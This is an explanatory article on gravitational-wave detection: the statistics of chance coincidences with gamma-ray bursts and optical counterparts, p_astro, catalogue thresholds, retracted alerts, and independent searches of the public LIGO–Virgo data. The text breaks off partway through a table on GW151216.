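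LIGO and Virgo released their first three-detector map a little over five hours after the merger. It placed the source about 130 million light-years away, in a region of 31 square degrees that telescopes in Chile could not observe for another five hours. A team using the one-metre Swope telescope then searched the known galaxies at about that distance. Its image from 10.9 hours after the merger showed a new point of light beside the centre of the galaxy NGC 4993. Five other teams photographed the same object within an hour, before the Swope team announced it.

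### From blue to red

A new point of light in the right region could still have been a coincidence. Neither the first brightness measurements nor the first spectrum, which was blue and had no distinct features, could distinguish it from a young supernova.

Over the next day the object stopped looking like a supernova. Its blue light faded by more than half each day, and its ultraviolet light was gone within 48 hours. It grew brighter in the near infrared, and its infrared light began to fade only after about a week. New spectra lacked the absorption lines that supernovae usually show.

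This behaviour matched a kilonova, the glow that theorists expected from the debris of a neutron-star merger. The debris is so rich in neutrons that atomic nuclei capture them faster than the nuclei can decay, which builds up heavy elements such as gold. Many of the new nuclei are radioactive, and their decay heats the debris and makes it shine. Some of the elements, the lanthanides, absorb blue light especially well, so debris that contains them glows mostly in the infrared. Infrared spectra from the Hubble Space Telescope had features consistent with lanthanides.

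X-rays appeared at the same position about nine days after the merger and radio waves after about sixteen, although earlier searches had found neither. They probably came from a different process, in which a fast jet of matter from the merger ran into the surrounding gas. The delay makes sense if the jet was not pointing straight at Earth, because its light would at first have missed us. Searches for neutrinos and extremely high-energy gamma rays found none from the source.

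### What had been predicted, and what was independent

Theorists had made the main predictions long before 2017. They proposed in the 1980s that neutron-star mergers cause short gamma-ray bursts, and Li and Paczyński described the radioactive glow, now called a kilonova, in 1998. By 2013, some models showed kilonovae shifting quickly from visible light to infrared. Physicists also expected the gamma rays to arrive soon after the gravitational waves, because general relativity requires both to travel at the same speed and a merger should launch its jet within a few seconds. The standard search for joint events therefore accepted gamma rays from one second before the merger to five seconds after it, and the 1.7-second delay was well inside that window.

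The gamma-ray burst gave off between a hundred and a million times less energy than other short bursts at known distances. Viewing the jet from the side could explain this, but nobody had predicted such a faint burst for this event.

Fermi, INTEGRAL and the telescopes shared no instruments or detection software with LIGO. Their teams were less separate, since the Fermi team had developed searches jointly with LIGO physicists, and astronomers pointed the telescopes at a region that LIGO and Virgo had chosen. These links matter less than they would in a joint analysis of strain data. Fermi's notice went out before LIGO had found a signal, so LIGO could not have influenced it. Telling astronomers where to look also could not have made a new object appear there.

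The galaxy's distance also provided a check on the reported strain. LIGO and Virgo inferred a distance of 85 to 155 million light-years from the strength of the waves, and the recession speed of NGC 4993 gives about 140 million. If the strain had been wrong by a factor of two, these distances would probably have disagreed. This test is much cruder than those with photon calibrators, but it doesn't depend on any equipment at the observatories.

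The light also helped identify what had merged. The gravitational waves indicated masses consistent with neutron stars, but they could not rule out black holes of the same mass. Glowing debris requires matter, so at least one of the two bodies was not a black hole.

### The chance of an accidental match

Gamma-ray bursts are common enough that one could have followed the merger by accident. *Gravitational Waves and Gamma-Rays from a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (2017), which the LIGO, Virgo, Fermi and INTEGRAL teams wrote together, calculates how likely this was. If short bursts arrive at random at a rate R, the chance that one falls within a time Δt of the merger, before or after, is about

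$$P_{\rm time}=2\,R\,\Delta t$$

Fermi had recorded 351 short gamma-ray bursts in 3,324 days with its monitor switched on 85% of the time, or about one every eight days of observing. At that rate, the chance of an unrelated burst falling within 1.74 seconds of the gravitational-wave signal is 5.0×10⁻⁶.

The directions also agreed. Fermi's monitor locates bursts poorly, and this one could have come from anywhere in about 1,100 square degrees. To find out how often such a broad region would match the LIGO–Virgo map by accident, the teams took Fermi's maps for 164 other short bursts and moved each one to ten random positions. About 1% agreed with the LIGO–Virgo map at least as well as the real one did. Since time and direction are independent, the chance of both matches is

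$$5.0\times10^{-6}\times0.01=5.0\times10^{-8}$$

or one in 20 million.

The teams made two of the choices in this calculation after seeing the burst, but neither matters much. They set the window equal to the delay they had observed. The standard six-second window would have raised the result only to about 8.6×10⁻⁸. They also counted only bursts shorter than two seconds, although this one lasted 2.0 ± 0.5 seconds. Fermi records about six times as many bursts when long ones are included, which would give about 3×10⁻⁷, or one in three million.

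The calculation also leaves out the visible light, X-rays and radio waves, so the full case for a common source is stronger than the one-in-20-million figure indicates.

### The burst 0.4 seconds after GW150914

Fermi's team had earlier reported a possible counterpart to the first gravitational-wave detection. *Fermi GBM Observations of LIGO Gravitational Wave Event GW150914* (Connaughton, Burns and colleagues, 2016) described a weak burst that began 0.4 seconds after the black-hole merger and lasted about a second. Neither the satellite's software nor a routine search of the recorded data had detected it. The team found it with a more sensitive search of the 30 seconds on either side of GW150914.

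That sensitivity has a cost, because a search that accepts weaker bursts also accepts more noise. In 61 hours of data from around that time, the same search found 27 bursts of this type at least as strong. To be cautious, the team assumed that the true rate could be somewhat higher, at 1.6×10⁻⁴ per second, or one every 1.7 hours. It then calculated the chance of an accidental match as

$$P=2\times3\times R\,\Delta t\left(1+\ln\frac{30}{0.256}\right)$$

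The 2 again allows for a burst on either side of the merger. The 3 is a trials factor, because the search compared the data with three model spectra and noise could have matched any of them. The bracket allows for the range of delays the team would have accepted, from about a quarter of a second to 30 seconds. The search ranked bursts by combining their rarity with their closeness to the merger, so a burst ten times rarer than this one that arrived 4 seconds after the merger would have ranked equally high. Counting all the combinations that would have ranked at least as high by accident multiplies the probability by 5.8. With Δt at 0.4 seconds, the result is 0.0022, or about one in 450.

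| | GW170817 | GW150914 |
|---|---|---|
| How often Fermi records a comparable burst | every 8 days | every 1.7 hours |
| Delay after the merger | 1.74 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Factor for a burst before or after | 2 | 2 |
| Factor for three model spectra | none | 3 |
| Factor for the range of delays | none | 5.8 |
| Factor for agreement in direction | 0.01 | not used |
| Chance of an accidental match | 5.0×10⁻⁸ | 2.2×10⁻³ |

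The weak burst after GW150914 followed the gravitational waves sooner than the 2017 burst did, yet an accidental match was about 44,000 times more likely. Most of the difference comes from how common such bursts are and how well the directions agree. Fermi could narrow the weak burst's direction only to about 3,000 square degrees. That region overlapped with LIGO's, but a region that large could easily do so by accident.

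The result for GW150914 also depends heavily on the assumption that a burst close to the merger deserves more weight. If every delay up to 30 seconds counts equally, the chance of an accident rises to

$$1-e^{-60\times3\times1.6\times10^{-4}}\approx2.8\%$$

Connaughton and colleagues give both figures but prefer the smaller one because they expected gamma rays to arrive at almost the same time as the gravitational waves. That expectation is reasonable for neutron stars, but it is less clear that it should apply to merging black holes, because there was no accepted theory of how they would produce gamma rays.

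### What INTEGRAL did not see

A second satellite, INTEGRAL, was observing at the time and could have confirmed the burst, but Savchenko, Ferrigno and colleagues (2016), in *INTEGRAL upper limits on gamma-ray emission*, found nothing unusual within half a second of it. INTEGRAL's detector has 30 to 40 times the effective area of Fermi's at the energies where Fermi recorded much of the signal. The team estimated that a real burst should have stood 5 to 15 standard deviations above the background, depending on its direction, and concluded that the burst was probably a random fluctuation in Fermi's background.

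However, the estimate assumes a particular spectrum, which the Fermi team could fit for only one of the possible directions. If the burst had fewer high-energy gamma rays, INTEGRAL might have missed it. Connaughton and colleagues accept that INTEGRAL's result rules out a spectrum as hard as the model used to first pick out the burst, but the burst was too weak for them to measure its real spectrum. This is a fair reply, but it also means that the burst could not be tested properly.

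Fermi measured about the same total energy arriving from GRB 170817A, the burst from the neutron-star merger, as from the 2015 burst. INTEGRAL detected the 2017 burst even though its gamma rays had lower energies, which should have made it harder for INTEGRAL to detect. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2017 burst delivered much of its energy within a tenth of a second and came from a different direction. But it makes INTEGRAL's failure to detect the 2015 burst harder to explain if that burst was real.

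### The dispute over Fermi's data

Greiner, Burgess and colleagues (2016), in *On the Fermi GBM Event 0.4 sec after GW 150914*, argued that Fermi's data could be explained without a burst. The signal was so faint that the busiest energy channel in the best-placed detector recorded only 13 gamma rays. The standard software fits the background with a method that is inaccurate for such small counts, and then treats the fitted background as exactly known.

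To see how much this mattered, the group simulated data with a burst of the reported brightness, with one ten times fainter and with no burst. The standard software reported a burst of about the same brightness in all three cases. The group's own method gave nearly zero when there was no burst. For the real data, it gave a fainter burst than the standard software had, with an uncertainty so large that the result was consistent with no burst. The spectra of other one-second stretches before and after the supposed burst looked much the same.

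The Fermi team replied in *On the interpretation of the Fermi GBM transient* (Connaughton, Burns and colleagues, 2018) that they had obtained the false-alarm rate by counting similar events in Fermi's data. The count doesn't depend on the spectrum they fitted afterwards, so a mistake in the fit wouldn't change the probability of 0.0022.

Greiner's group seems right that the published brightness and spectrum can't be trusted, and the Fermi team seems right that this doesn't change how rare the event was. But one in 450 isn't strong evidence, because a search of 450 mergers should produce about one such match from noise alone.

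Two other studies looked at whether the burst looked like it came from a real source. *Is the GW150914-GBM really associated with the GW150914?* (2016) found that most of the excess came from detectors that were badly placed to see the merger, while the well-placed ones recorded nothing unusual. The Fermi team thought the burst had come from almost directly underneath the satellite, where a source produces similar counts in most of the detectors. The team had searched 30 days of data for times when counts in nearly all the detectors rose or fell together, and found 20, including the burst itself. Six were drops, which a gamma-ray source can't cause, so background noise sometimes produces this pattern.

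However, *Analysis of Sub-threshold Short Gamma-ray Bursts in Fermi GBM Data* (2018) used bursts that another satellite, Swift, had also detected to show that the sensitive search can recover real bursts as weak as this one. The burst could therefore have been real, but this doesn't show that it was, because the search also picks up noise of the same strength.

Savchenko, who led the INTEGRAL study, also co-wrote Greiner's paper, so those two objections were not fully independent. Andreas von Kienlin co-wrote both the Fermi paper that reported the burst and the INTEGRAL paper that cast doubt on it.

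### Why merging black holes should be dark

Black holes have no surface or debris that could glow, so a merger in empty space should produce no light. Any gamma rays would have to come from matter around the black holes, and Savchenko and colleagues explain why there should be very little of it. A star that collapses into a black hole may leave a disc of gas, but the black hole swallows the disc within minutes, usually long before merging with another black hole. The thin gas between the stars could produce at most about 2.5×10³⁷ ergs per second. If the Fermi burst came from GW150914, its luminosity was about 1.8×10⁴⁹ ergs per second, roughly 700 billion times more.

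If a black hole had enough electric charge, a merger could turn up to a quarter of its gravitational-wave energy into light, but physicists expect any such charge to leak away. After the Fermi report, theorists proposed other ways to produce a burst, such as unusual surroundings with enough gas to power it. Coming late doesn't make these ideas worthless, but they can't support the claim the way predictions made before 2017 supported the kilonova, because an explanation devised to fit a burst will fit it whether or not the burst was real.

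### Adding one weak signal to another

A small probability of coincidence is only half of what physicists need. They also need to know how often real joint events should occur. *A Joint Ranking Statistic for Multi-messenger Astronomical Searches with Gravitational Waves* (2021) puts the two together. If both signals are certainly real, the odds that they have the same source are roughly

$$\text{odds}\approx\frac{R_{\rm joint}}{R_{\rm GW}\,R_{\rm GRB}\,\Delta t}$$

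before one takes direction and distance into account. The top is the rate of real joint detections, and the bottom is the rate of accidental ones. For GW170817, the paper uses 0.14 joint detections a year, 0.8 neutron-star mergers a year, 40 short gamma-ray bursts a year and a window of six seconds. These give odds of about 23,000 to 1 in favour of a common source.

Nobody knows what fraction of black-hole mergers produce a burst that Fermi can detect, and it may be zero. The chance of an accidental match with GW150914 was about one in 450, so unless at least about one merger in 450 produces a detectable burst, an accident is the better explanation. *A Joint Fermi-GBM and LIGO/Virgo Analysis of Compact Binary Mergers* (2020) searched Fermi's data around the candidates from the first two observing runs. Every method recovered the 2017 burst, but the search found no additional coincidences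 that the team considered credible. Those runs included too few black-hole mergers to settle whether the fraction is above one in 450, but they gave no support to the claim that GW150914 produced a burst.

The odds also fall if either signal might be noise. Searches for weak joint events accept many doubtful candidates from both kinds of detector, and some of these will match by chance. *Potential Gravitational-wave and Gamma-ray Multi-messenger Candidate from Oct. 30, 2015* (2019) describes a search that accepted gamma rays up to 3.4 seconds after a possible merger. It had so many candidates that one accidental match was expected in the 48 days searched. Finding one match was therefore no evidence of a real joint event, so any evidence had to come from the strength of the match and how well the directions agreed.

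INTEGRAL's weak pulse in 2017 was different because Fermi's detection had already fixed the time to search. A pulse of that strength had about a one in 2,400 chance of falling within any given second, and INTEGRAL's team could not choose from thousands of seconds. A weak signal can be good evidence when a strong one has already determined when and where it should appear.

### The flare after GW190521

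On May 21, 2019, LIGO and Virgo detected GW190521, a merger of two black holes with a combined mass of about 150 Suns. The Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a camera in California that repeatedly photographs the sky, later recorded a flare at the centre of a distant galaxy, where a disc of gas circles a much larger black hole. In 2020 Matthew Graham and colleagues proposed that the merger happened inside this disc. They suggested that it set the new black hole moving through the disc, and that the flare came from gas heated along the way.

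This proposal answers the main theoretical objection, since the disc supplies the matter that merging black holes normally lack. The timing is much weaker evidence than in 2017, because the flare began about a month after the merger rather than 1.74 seconds. The region of sky that could have contained GW190521 also held thousands of such galaxies, which can flare for other reasons. Later statistical studies concluded that the link might be real but that the observations were not enough to establish it.

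### S250818k and a supernova

For the candidate S250818k, from August 18, 2025, the gravitational-wave signal itself was probably noise. According to *KilonovaSCORER* (2026), the initial analysis gave it a 29% probability of being a neutron-star merger and a 71% probability of coming from a disturbance on Earth. Astronomers followed it up anyway because such mergers are rare and this one would have been very strange. Its chirp mass was probably below 0.87 solar masses, the value for two bodies that each weigh as much as the Sun, so at least one body would have been lighter than the Sun. Ordinary stellar collapse is not expected to produce neutron stars that light.

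ZTF soon found a new object, AT2025ulz, in the region where the source might be. It had appeared within about three hours of the signal, and for two days it faded and reddened much as the 2017 kilonova had. It then brightened again, as a supernova does.

*ENGRAVE follow-up of a type IIb supernova* (2026) reports that spectra from the Very Large Telescope in Chile identified AT2025ulz as a type IIb supernova, the explosion of a star that had already lost most of its hydrogen. The explosion heats the star's thin outer layer, which then cools quickly, and this can look like a kilonova for the first few days. The team concluded that the object was unrelated to S250818k. Hubble observations also suggested that it was not a kilonova. *AT2025ulz and S250818k* (2025) reports that the object was too blue for a kilonova and about five times brighter in green light than the 2017 kilonova. A kilonova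 that bright would have needed more debris than two such light bodies could easily produce.

The search area was so large that a misleading match was likely. It covered 949 square degrees at a distance of about 850 million light-years, a volume several thousand times larger than astronomers searched for GW170817. *Optimizing Kilonova Searches* (2025) lists 121 catalogued objects in the region that might have been the source. With so many candidates, astronomers could expect a few to resemble a kilonova at first. The host galaxy also seems to be about 1.3 billion light-years away, roughly two standard deviations farther than the signal suggested.

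The link is still possible, because some theorists think a supernova could contain a merger. In this "superkilonova" scenario, a fast-spinning star collapses, its core or the disc around it breaks into unusually light neutron stars, and two of these merge inside the explosion. *Identification of a Radio Counterpart to SN 2025ulz* (2026) reports faint radio waves from the supernova and finds them compatible with this idea, provided that a later analysis of the gravitational-wave data supports the association. But the radio waves are only weak evidence for it, because ordinary supernovae can also give them off.

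By late 2025 there was a second candidate of this kind, S251112cm, which noise would imitate about once in four years. *A Tale of Two Type IIb Supernovae* (2026) discusses a possible supernova counterpart for each, and describes the superkilonova scenario as largely speculative. It also cites an estimate that the match between S250818k and its supernova had about a 9% probability of being accidental, and that the two were 73.5% likely to be unrelated. The second number seems to follow from the first:

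$$0.71+0.29\times0.09\approx0.74$$

The signal and the object are unrelated if the signal was noise, or if it was real and the match was accidental. The remaining 26% overstates the chance that they are related. The calculation treats a 9% chance of an accidental match as if it meant a 91% chance of a common source, although nobody has ever confirmed that a supernova can produce such a merger. It also leaves out how poorly the object fits an ordinary kilonova.

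Another paper titled *AT2025ulz and S250818k* (2025), which drew on a survey of galaxy spectra, notes that astronomers had not confidently identified a second counterpart in the eight years since GW170817. The supernova is not a confident identification either. More observations could show whether it was an unusual explosion, but they can't show that LIGO and Virgo recorded a gravitational wave that night.

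## How are doubtful candidates graded, and what happens to alerts that fail?

The initial analysis of S250818k, the candidate that some astronomers linked to a supernova, gave it a 29% chance of being a real merger. The false-alarm rate alone can't give this probability, because it measures only how often noise reaches a given rank, and the probability also depends on how often real signals do. If real signals of some kind reach that rank once a century and noise does so once a decade, a candidate of that kind is probably noise.

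### From a rate to a probability

Physicists combine the two in the probability of astrophysical origin, p_astro. For a candidate with rank x, it is

$$p_{\rm astro}(x)=\frac{s(x)}{s(x)+n(x)}$$

where s(x) is the number of signals they expect per year at about that rank, and n(x) is the number of noise events. The false-alarm rate leaves out s(x) altogether, and it adds up the noise at every rank from x upwards.

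Suppose a search finds two candidates with a rank of 9.0, one that looks like a pair of black holes and one that looks like a pair of neutron stars. For each kind, noise produces one candidate a year that ranks at least this high, so both candidates have a false-alarm rate of one a year. Of these noise candidates, 0.2 a year of each kind rank between 9.0 and 9.1. If physicists expect 1.8 black-hole signals a year in that range, the first candidate has a p_astro of 1.8/2.0, or 90%. If they expect only 0.01 neutron-star signals a year, the second has a p_astro of 0.01/0.21, or about 5%.

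Real candidates differ in the same way. GraceDB's *LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA Public Alerts*, the official list of alerts, lists S251017di, from October 2025, with a false-alarm rate of 2.2 a year, a 2% chance of being a neutron-star merger and a 98% chance of being noise. In *GWTC-5.0*, a black-hole candidate from May 2024 has the same false-alarm rate from the GstLAL pipeline but a p_astro of 81%.

To estimate s(x), physicists check how software injections rank, then scale the result to the merger rate estimated from past detections. They also have to assume which masses and spins are common. According to the methods paper for *GWTC-5.0*, most pipelines base this assumption on the mergers found up to 2020. GstLAL instead uses the Salpeter function, a simple curve that astronomers devised to describe the masses of newborn stars.

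These assumptions favour familiar sources. An unusual merger has a low s(x), so its p_astro can be low even if its signal is as clear as an ordinary merger's. This is reasonable for a list meant to be mostly right, but it makes p_astro a poor guide to whether the first example of a new kind of source is real.

### LVT151012 becomes GW151012

LVT151012, the weak candidate of October 2015, had a false-alarm probability of 2% in the PyCBC search, meaning that noise alone had a 2% chance of producing anything that strong in the whole search. In 2016 the collaborations put its p_astro, the probability that the signal was real, at about 87%. This was lower than 98% because real signals of that strength were also uncommon, and physicists expected only about seven of them for every noise event. The collaborations named it LVT, for LIGO–Virgo trigger, to distinguish it from the confirmed detections.

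In 2018 the collaborations searched the O1 and O2 data again for their first catalogue. With improved methods, PyCBC's false-alarm rate for LVT151012 fell from one per 2.3 years to about one per six years, and GstLAL's fell from one per 1.1 years to about one per 126 years. The collaborations also dropped the LVT label and gave a GW name to every candidate that met the catalogue's threshold, so LVT151012 became GW151012.

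The event's status changed without any new data, partly because the searches had become better at separating signals from noise and partly because the collaborations had changed the criteria for a GW name. The name now requires much less evidence than GW150914 had.

### What the catalogues let in

The official catalogues, called Gravitational-Wave Transient Catalogs (GWTC), are cumulative. The first two used different thresholds, but since *GWTC-3* (2021) a candidate has needed a p_astro of at least 0.5 in at least one pipeline to be included. Physicists also check the data around the stronger candidates and remove any that turn out to be instrumental.

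| Catalogue | Data up to | Threshold for a listing | Total listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWTC-1 (2018) | end of O2 | p_astro above 0.5 and less than one false alarm per 30 days | 11 |
| GWTC-2 (2020) | first half of O3 | less than two false alarms a year | 50 |
| GWTC-3 (2021) | end of O3 | p_astro of at least 0.5 | 90 |
| GWTC-4.0 (2025) | first part of O4 | p_astro of at least 0.5 | 218 |
| GWTC-5.0 (2026) | second part of O4 | p_astro of at least 0.5 | 390 |

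GWTC-5.0 added 161 candidates from new data and 11 from searching the first part of O4 again with updated pipelines. *GWTC-5* (2026), an article on the German site astronews.com, reports that 68 further candidates were still under evaluation in May 2026.

A threshold of 0.5 lets in some noise, and p_astro itself gives an estimate of how much. Each candidate has a probability of 1 − p_astro of being false, so adding these up gives the expected number of false entries:

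$$N_{\rm false}=\sum_i\left(1-p_{{\rm astro},i}\right)$$

Ten candidates with a p_astro of 0.9 should include about one that is noise. For the 161 new candidates in GWTC-5.0, taking the highest p_astro that any pipeline gave each one, the sum is about 18. Nearly all of it comes from 56 weak candidates for which every pipeline gave a false-alarm rate of at least one a year. The other 105 should include only about one false entry. (*GWTC-5.0* quotes a purity of about 88% for the stronger group, but that figure fits the whole list much better.)

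For this reason, the collaborations estimate masses and distances only for candidates with a false-alarm rate below one per year. Studies of how many black holes exist, or of whether general relativity is correct, use this stricter list or a smaller one.

The threshold also excludes some real signals. GWTC-5.0 comes with a public list of 1,725 weaker candidates from the same period, each with a p_astro below 0.5. *GWTC-5.0* estimates that about 32 of them are real. Lowering the threshold would recover some of these signals, but most of the added candidates would be noise.

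Williams and Williams (2026), in *Lurkers at the Threshold*, re-examined the weak candidates from the first part of O4 using only public data and software. There were 42 candidates with a p_astro of at least 0.5 but a false-alarm rate of at least one a year, and their p_astro values imply that 13.4 of them are false. They fitted waveforms to each candidate and got usable results for 29. Of the other 13, five seemed to be glitches, six gave results that could not be interpreted reliably, and two looked like noise. The original search had given those two signal-to-noise ratios of 9.0 and 8.4, but the fits found only 0.8 for both.

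Going by p_astro, only 4.4 of the predicted 13.4 false entries should be among the 13 candidates that failed, and the other nine should be among the 29 that passed. The close match between the number of failures and the predicted number of false entries is therefore misleading. A weak noise event can look just like a weak merger, even to someone who examines it individually, so physicists can use the sum to estimate how many entries are false but not to identify them.

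### How often the pipelines disagree

The sum is only as accurate as the probabilities in it, and the four pipelines often give very different probabilities for the same candidate. Of the 161 new candidates in GWTC-5.0, only 53 had a p_astro of at least 0.5 in all four pipelines, and 49 reached it in just one. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because the cWB-BBH pipeline searches only for black holes and only when both LIGO detectors are running. But even the three pipelines that use matched filters all gave at least 0.5 to only 82 candidates.

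A candidate from April 20, 2024, when only Hanford was observing, shows how such disagreements arise. PyCBC estimated that noise would produce something similar once in 13 years and gave the candidate a p_astro of 0.98. GstLAL, which deliberately ranks single-detector candidates lower, estimated that noise would do so 350 times a year and gave it a p_astro of 0.02. The third matched-filter pipeline, MBTA, accepts single-detector candidates only if their chirp mass is below 7 solar masses, and this one's was about 25. The catalogue includes the candidate, with an estimate of its masses, even though three of the four pipelines either rejected it or could not have listed it.

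For the weak candidates that Williams and Williams studied, the false-alarm rates from different matched-filter pipelines typically differed by a factor of 24, and in one case by 600. The pipelines disagree much less about strong signals.

Accepting a candidate when any one pipeline favours it finds more signals, but it also gives several pipelines the chance to mistake noise for a signal. Agreement between pipelines may be a useful extra check. Williams and Williams failed to get usable results for five of the nine candidates that only one pipeline had found, compared with eight of the other 33. But they made this comparison after seeing the results, and a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

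### Alerts within minutes

A catalogue can take more than a year to prepare, but a kilonova fades in days, so astronomers rely on public alerts that go out within minutes. An alert gives the candidate's time and false-alarm rate, a map of where its source might be, and the probabilities that it came from each type of merger or from noise.

An alert rests on weaker evidence than a catalogue entry. The live searches can compare a candidate only with noise recorded up to that moment, and they use data that have not had their final calibration or cleaning. Computer faults sometimes make them miss data. One search is designed to detect neutron stars before they merge, so it has only part of the signal.

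During O3, an alert for a merger required a false-alarm rate below one per two months. In O4 the collaborations also published much weaker candidates, but marked an alert as significant only if its false-alarm rate was below one per 30 days, after allowing for the number of searches running at once. A rapid response team on duty day and night checked every significant alert, but nobody checked the 5,136 weaker ones by hand.

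If the team decides a candidate is no longer of interest, it publishes a retraction. *Virgo Detector Characterization and Data Quality* (2022) reports that the collaborations retracted 24 of the 80 alerts in O3 (30%), with 16 of the retractions in the second half of the run. For O4, GraceDB lists 283 significant alerts and 29 retractions, about 10%.

Two of the O3 retractions came on the same day, January 6, 2020. *The SPIIR online coherent pipeline to search for gravitational waves* (2020) traces both to strong scattered-light noise at Livingston, one day before LIGO changed the controls there to reduce it. Virgo's data caused only two retractions in the whole run. In one of them, bad weather had produced scattered-light glitches, and the matching waveform overlapped them in time and frequency as its frequency rose.

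Most retracted alerts had little support from the start. In the second half of O3, most had an SNR above 5 in only one detector. In the second part of O4, the collaborations retracted nine of 114 significant alerts. Three came from the search that looks for neutron stars before they merge, and the regular searches found nothing once the rest of the data arrived. Each of the other six was significant in only one pipeline. None of the nine reappeared in the later search, even among candidates as weak as those that noise produces twice a day, so there is no sign that the collaborations retracted a real signal.

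### Alerts that fade

Other alerts fail without a retraction. Of the 105 alerts left from the second part of O4, the later search confirmed 94 with a false-alarm rate below one a year. The remaining 11 had become weaker. Five of these are still in the main catalogue because their p_astro is at least 0.5, but the other six are not.

The most extreme case was S240422ed, from April 2024. GstLAL first estimated that noise would produce such a candidate less than once in 100,000 years. After the detectors had run for longer, the estimate rose to about once in 35 days, roughly a million times more often. At the time of the alert, GstLAL had recorded hardly any noise with a similar combination of SNR and fit to the waveform, but the later data contained more.

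A retraction means that someone examined the candidate and found a reason to reject it. For S240422ed, the recorded signal stayed the same and only the background estimate changed. The collaborations published the new false-alarm rate but did not retract the alert. Counting only retractions therefore underestimates how many alerts were probably false.

### Did open retraction help or harm trust?

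Nobody seems to have measured how retractions affected astronomers' trust in the alerts. False alerts can waste observing time, since astronomers may interrupt other observations to follow up a glitch. A project that withdrew 30% of its public announcements could also look careless, especially in a field that had spent decades living down Weber's claims.

Some false alerts are expected at this threshold. The threshold allows one false alarm per 30 days, or about ten over the 293 days of the second part of O4, and the collaborations retracted nine alerts in that period. Because the threshold depends only on the false-alarm rate, S251017di could become a significant alert although it was 98% likely to be noise. Astronomers could see both its false-alarm rate and its probability of being noise, and decide whether to observe. The team later retracted the alert.

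Open retraction probably raised trust overall, because outsiders could see how often the alerts were wrong and that the team corrected them quickly. A retraction also shows that the checks can catch a bad candidate. S240422ed is more worrying because its published false-alarm rate was wrong by a factor of a million, and examining the signal more carefully would not have revealed the error.

The collaborations could avoid most retractions by waiting for two detectors or two pipelines to agree, but this would delay or suppress some alerts for real events. The alert for GW170817 could have been one of these, because the live search at first registered the signal only at Hanford.

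## Can outsiders find the same signals, and others, in the public data?

Anyone can search the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA data for gravitational waves, because the collaborations publish the data in an online archive, the Gravitational Wave Open Science Center. Several outside groups have used it to build their own catalogues of signals. These groups generally agree with the collaborations about strong signals, but they often disagree with the collaborations and with each other about weak ones.

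### What the archive contains

The first public data, from initial LIGO, came out in 2014. *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA through the Second Part* (2026) describes the latest release, which covers the second part of O4. That part ended in January 2025 and the paper on its release came out in May 2026, so for more than a year only the collaborations could use the data. The collaborations plan to release the third part in December 2026. Outsiders usually get the official list of signals along with the data, so they already know where the strongest ones are.

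The main product is the strain, with 16,384 values a second for each detector. The files also show, for every second, whether the data passed the quality checks and whether a hardware injection was running. Data that failed the category 1 checks are blank, and make up less than 1% of each detector's observing time in the latest release. Separate files give hourly estimates of LIGO's calibration error, which the published strain still contains.

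Most of what the detectors record stays private. A year of strain from one detector takes up about 4 terabytes, out of several thousand terabytes of data in total. LIGO has hundreds of thousands of auxiliary channels but released only 25 for the first two parts of O4, the ones it uses to subtract noise and flag bad data. It has released others on request, for example for a study of noise subtraction.

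### Two families of catalogues

Alexander Nitz and colleagues began the Open Gravitational-wave Catalogs with *1-OGC* (2018). For the second edition, *2-OGC* (2019), which covers O1 and O2, Nitz, Dent and colleagues changed how they ranked candidates to allow for unsteady noise and changes in the detectors' sensitivity. They also ran a separate search for black holes that favoured some masses over others. *2-OGC* reports 14 black-hole mergers with a p_astro above 0.5, compared with ten in the first official catalogue. The only neutron-star merger it reports is GW170817.

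These two catalogues used PyCBC, one of the official pipelines, so they tested the collaborations' settings more than their software. A later edition, *4-OGC* (2021), extends the series to the end of O3. *Mining the Alerts* (2025) combines *4-OGC* with more than 200 new black-hole candidates from O4, which it takes from the collaborations' own public alerts. It gives outsiders early mass estimates but does not test whether the candidates are real.

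A group at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton wrote its own pipeline. *A New Search Pipeline for Compact Binary Mergers* (Venumadhav, Zackay and colleagues, 2019) describes new ways to choose waveforms, reject glitches and combine data from the two LIGO detectors. The group later searched O2 and O3 as well. According to *A machine learning-enabled search for binary black hole mergers* (2025), the group found 65 significant candidates in the O3 data from Hanford and Livingston, 16 of which nobody had reported before. The official catalogues list 70 events from the same two detectors, so by this count the group recovered at most 49 of them.

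*GW190711_030756 and GW200114_020818* (2026) discusses how two of the group's new candidates, each with black holes of very unequal mass, might have formed.

### Correcting for drifting noise

One of the IAS group's improvements deals with noise that slowly gets louder and quieter. If a search uses the wrong noise level, its SNRs are wrong too. Physicists need to measure the noise separately at each frequency, which takes about 1,000 seconds of data, but LIGO's noise can change within about ten seconds.

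Suppose the noise has 20% more power than the search assumes. Everything the filter produces is then too large by a factor of √1.2, or about 1.10, and a random fluctuation with a true SNR of 7.3 appears to have an SNR of 8.0. In steady noise, the chance that a fluctuation exceeds an SNR of x is about

$$P(\rho>x)\approx e^{-x^2/2}$$

so fluctuations above 7.3 are about 200 times as common as fluctuations above 8. Even if the noise is 20% too loud only 1% of the time, that 1% produces about twice as many false triggers above 8 as the other 99%.

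The IAS group can't measure the whole noise spectrum again every few seconds. It can, however, measure one number, the variance v of the filter's output, to within about 2% in 16 seconds. It then corrects the SNR:

$$\rho_{\rm corrected}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{v}}$$

This removes many false triggers, so fewer of them rank above a real signal with an SNR of 8. The correction can also raise the SNR of a signal that arrives when the noise is quiet. If v is 0.85, an SNR of 7.5 becomes 8.1. Drifts of this size are easy to miss because the data look normal on a spectrogram when v is between 0.85 and 1.2.

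*Detecting Gravitational Waves in Data with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Zackay, Venumadhav and colleagues, 2019) reports that this correction alone increased the volume of space the group could search by at least 15%. The search reached about 5% farther, as if its threshold had fallen from 8 to 7.6.

The group also fills the gap left by a removed glitch with values calculated to contribute nothing to the filter's output, which leaves the neighbouring data usable. The edges of a blank gap would disturb the filter. In one example, the noise stayed more than 10% too large for about two seconds on either side. The group used LIGO's hardware injections from O1 to check that its later tests did not reject real signals. Every injection that produced a trigger passed the test of signal shape.

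### GW151216

The group's search of O1 produced one new candidate, GW151216, with an SNR of 8.5. *1-OGC* had already listed it as too weak to claim. Zackay, Venumadhav and colleagues (2019), in *A Highly Spinning and Aligned Binary Black Hole Merger*, estimated from 20,000 time slides that noise would produce something similar once in 52 observing runs like O1. But this counted only noise in the same mass class, and the search had five classes. If the other classes had similar rates, the chance of at least one such accident in O1 was

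$$1-e^{-5/52}\approx9\%$$

The authors expected about one real merger a month in this mass class, based on six official detections, and concluded that the candidate was 71% likely to be real. Other analyses gave very different answers:

| Analysis | Probability that GW151216 is real |
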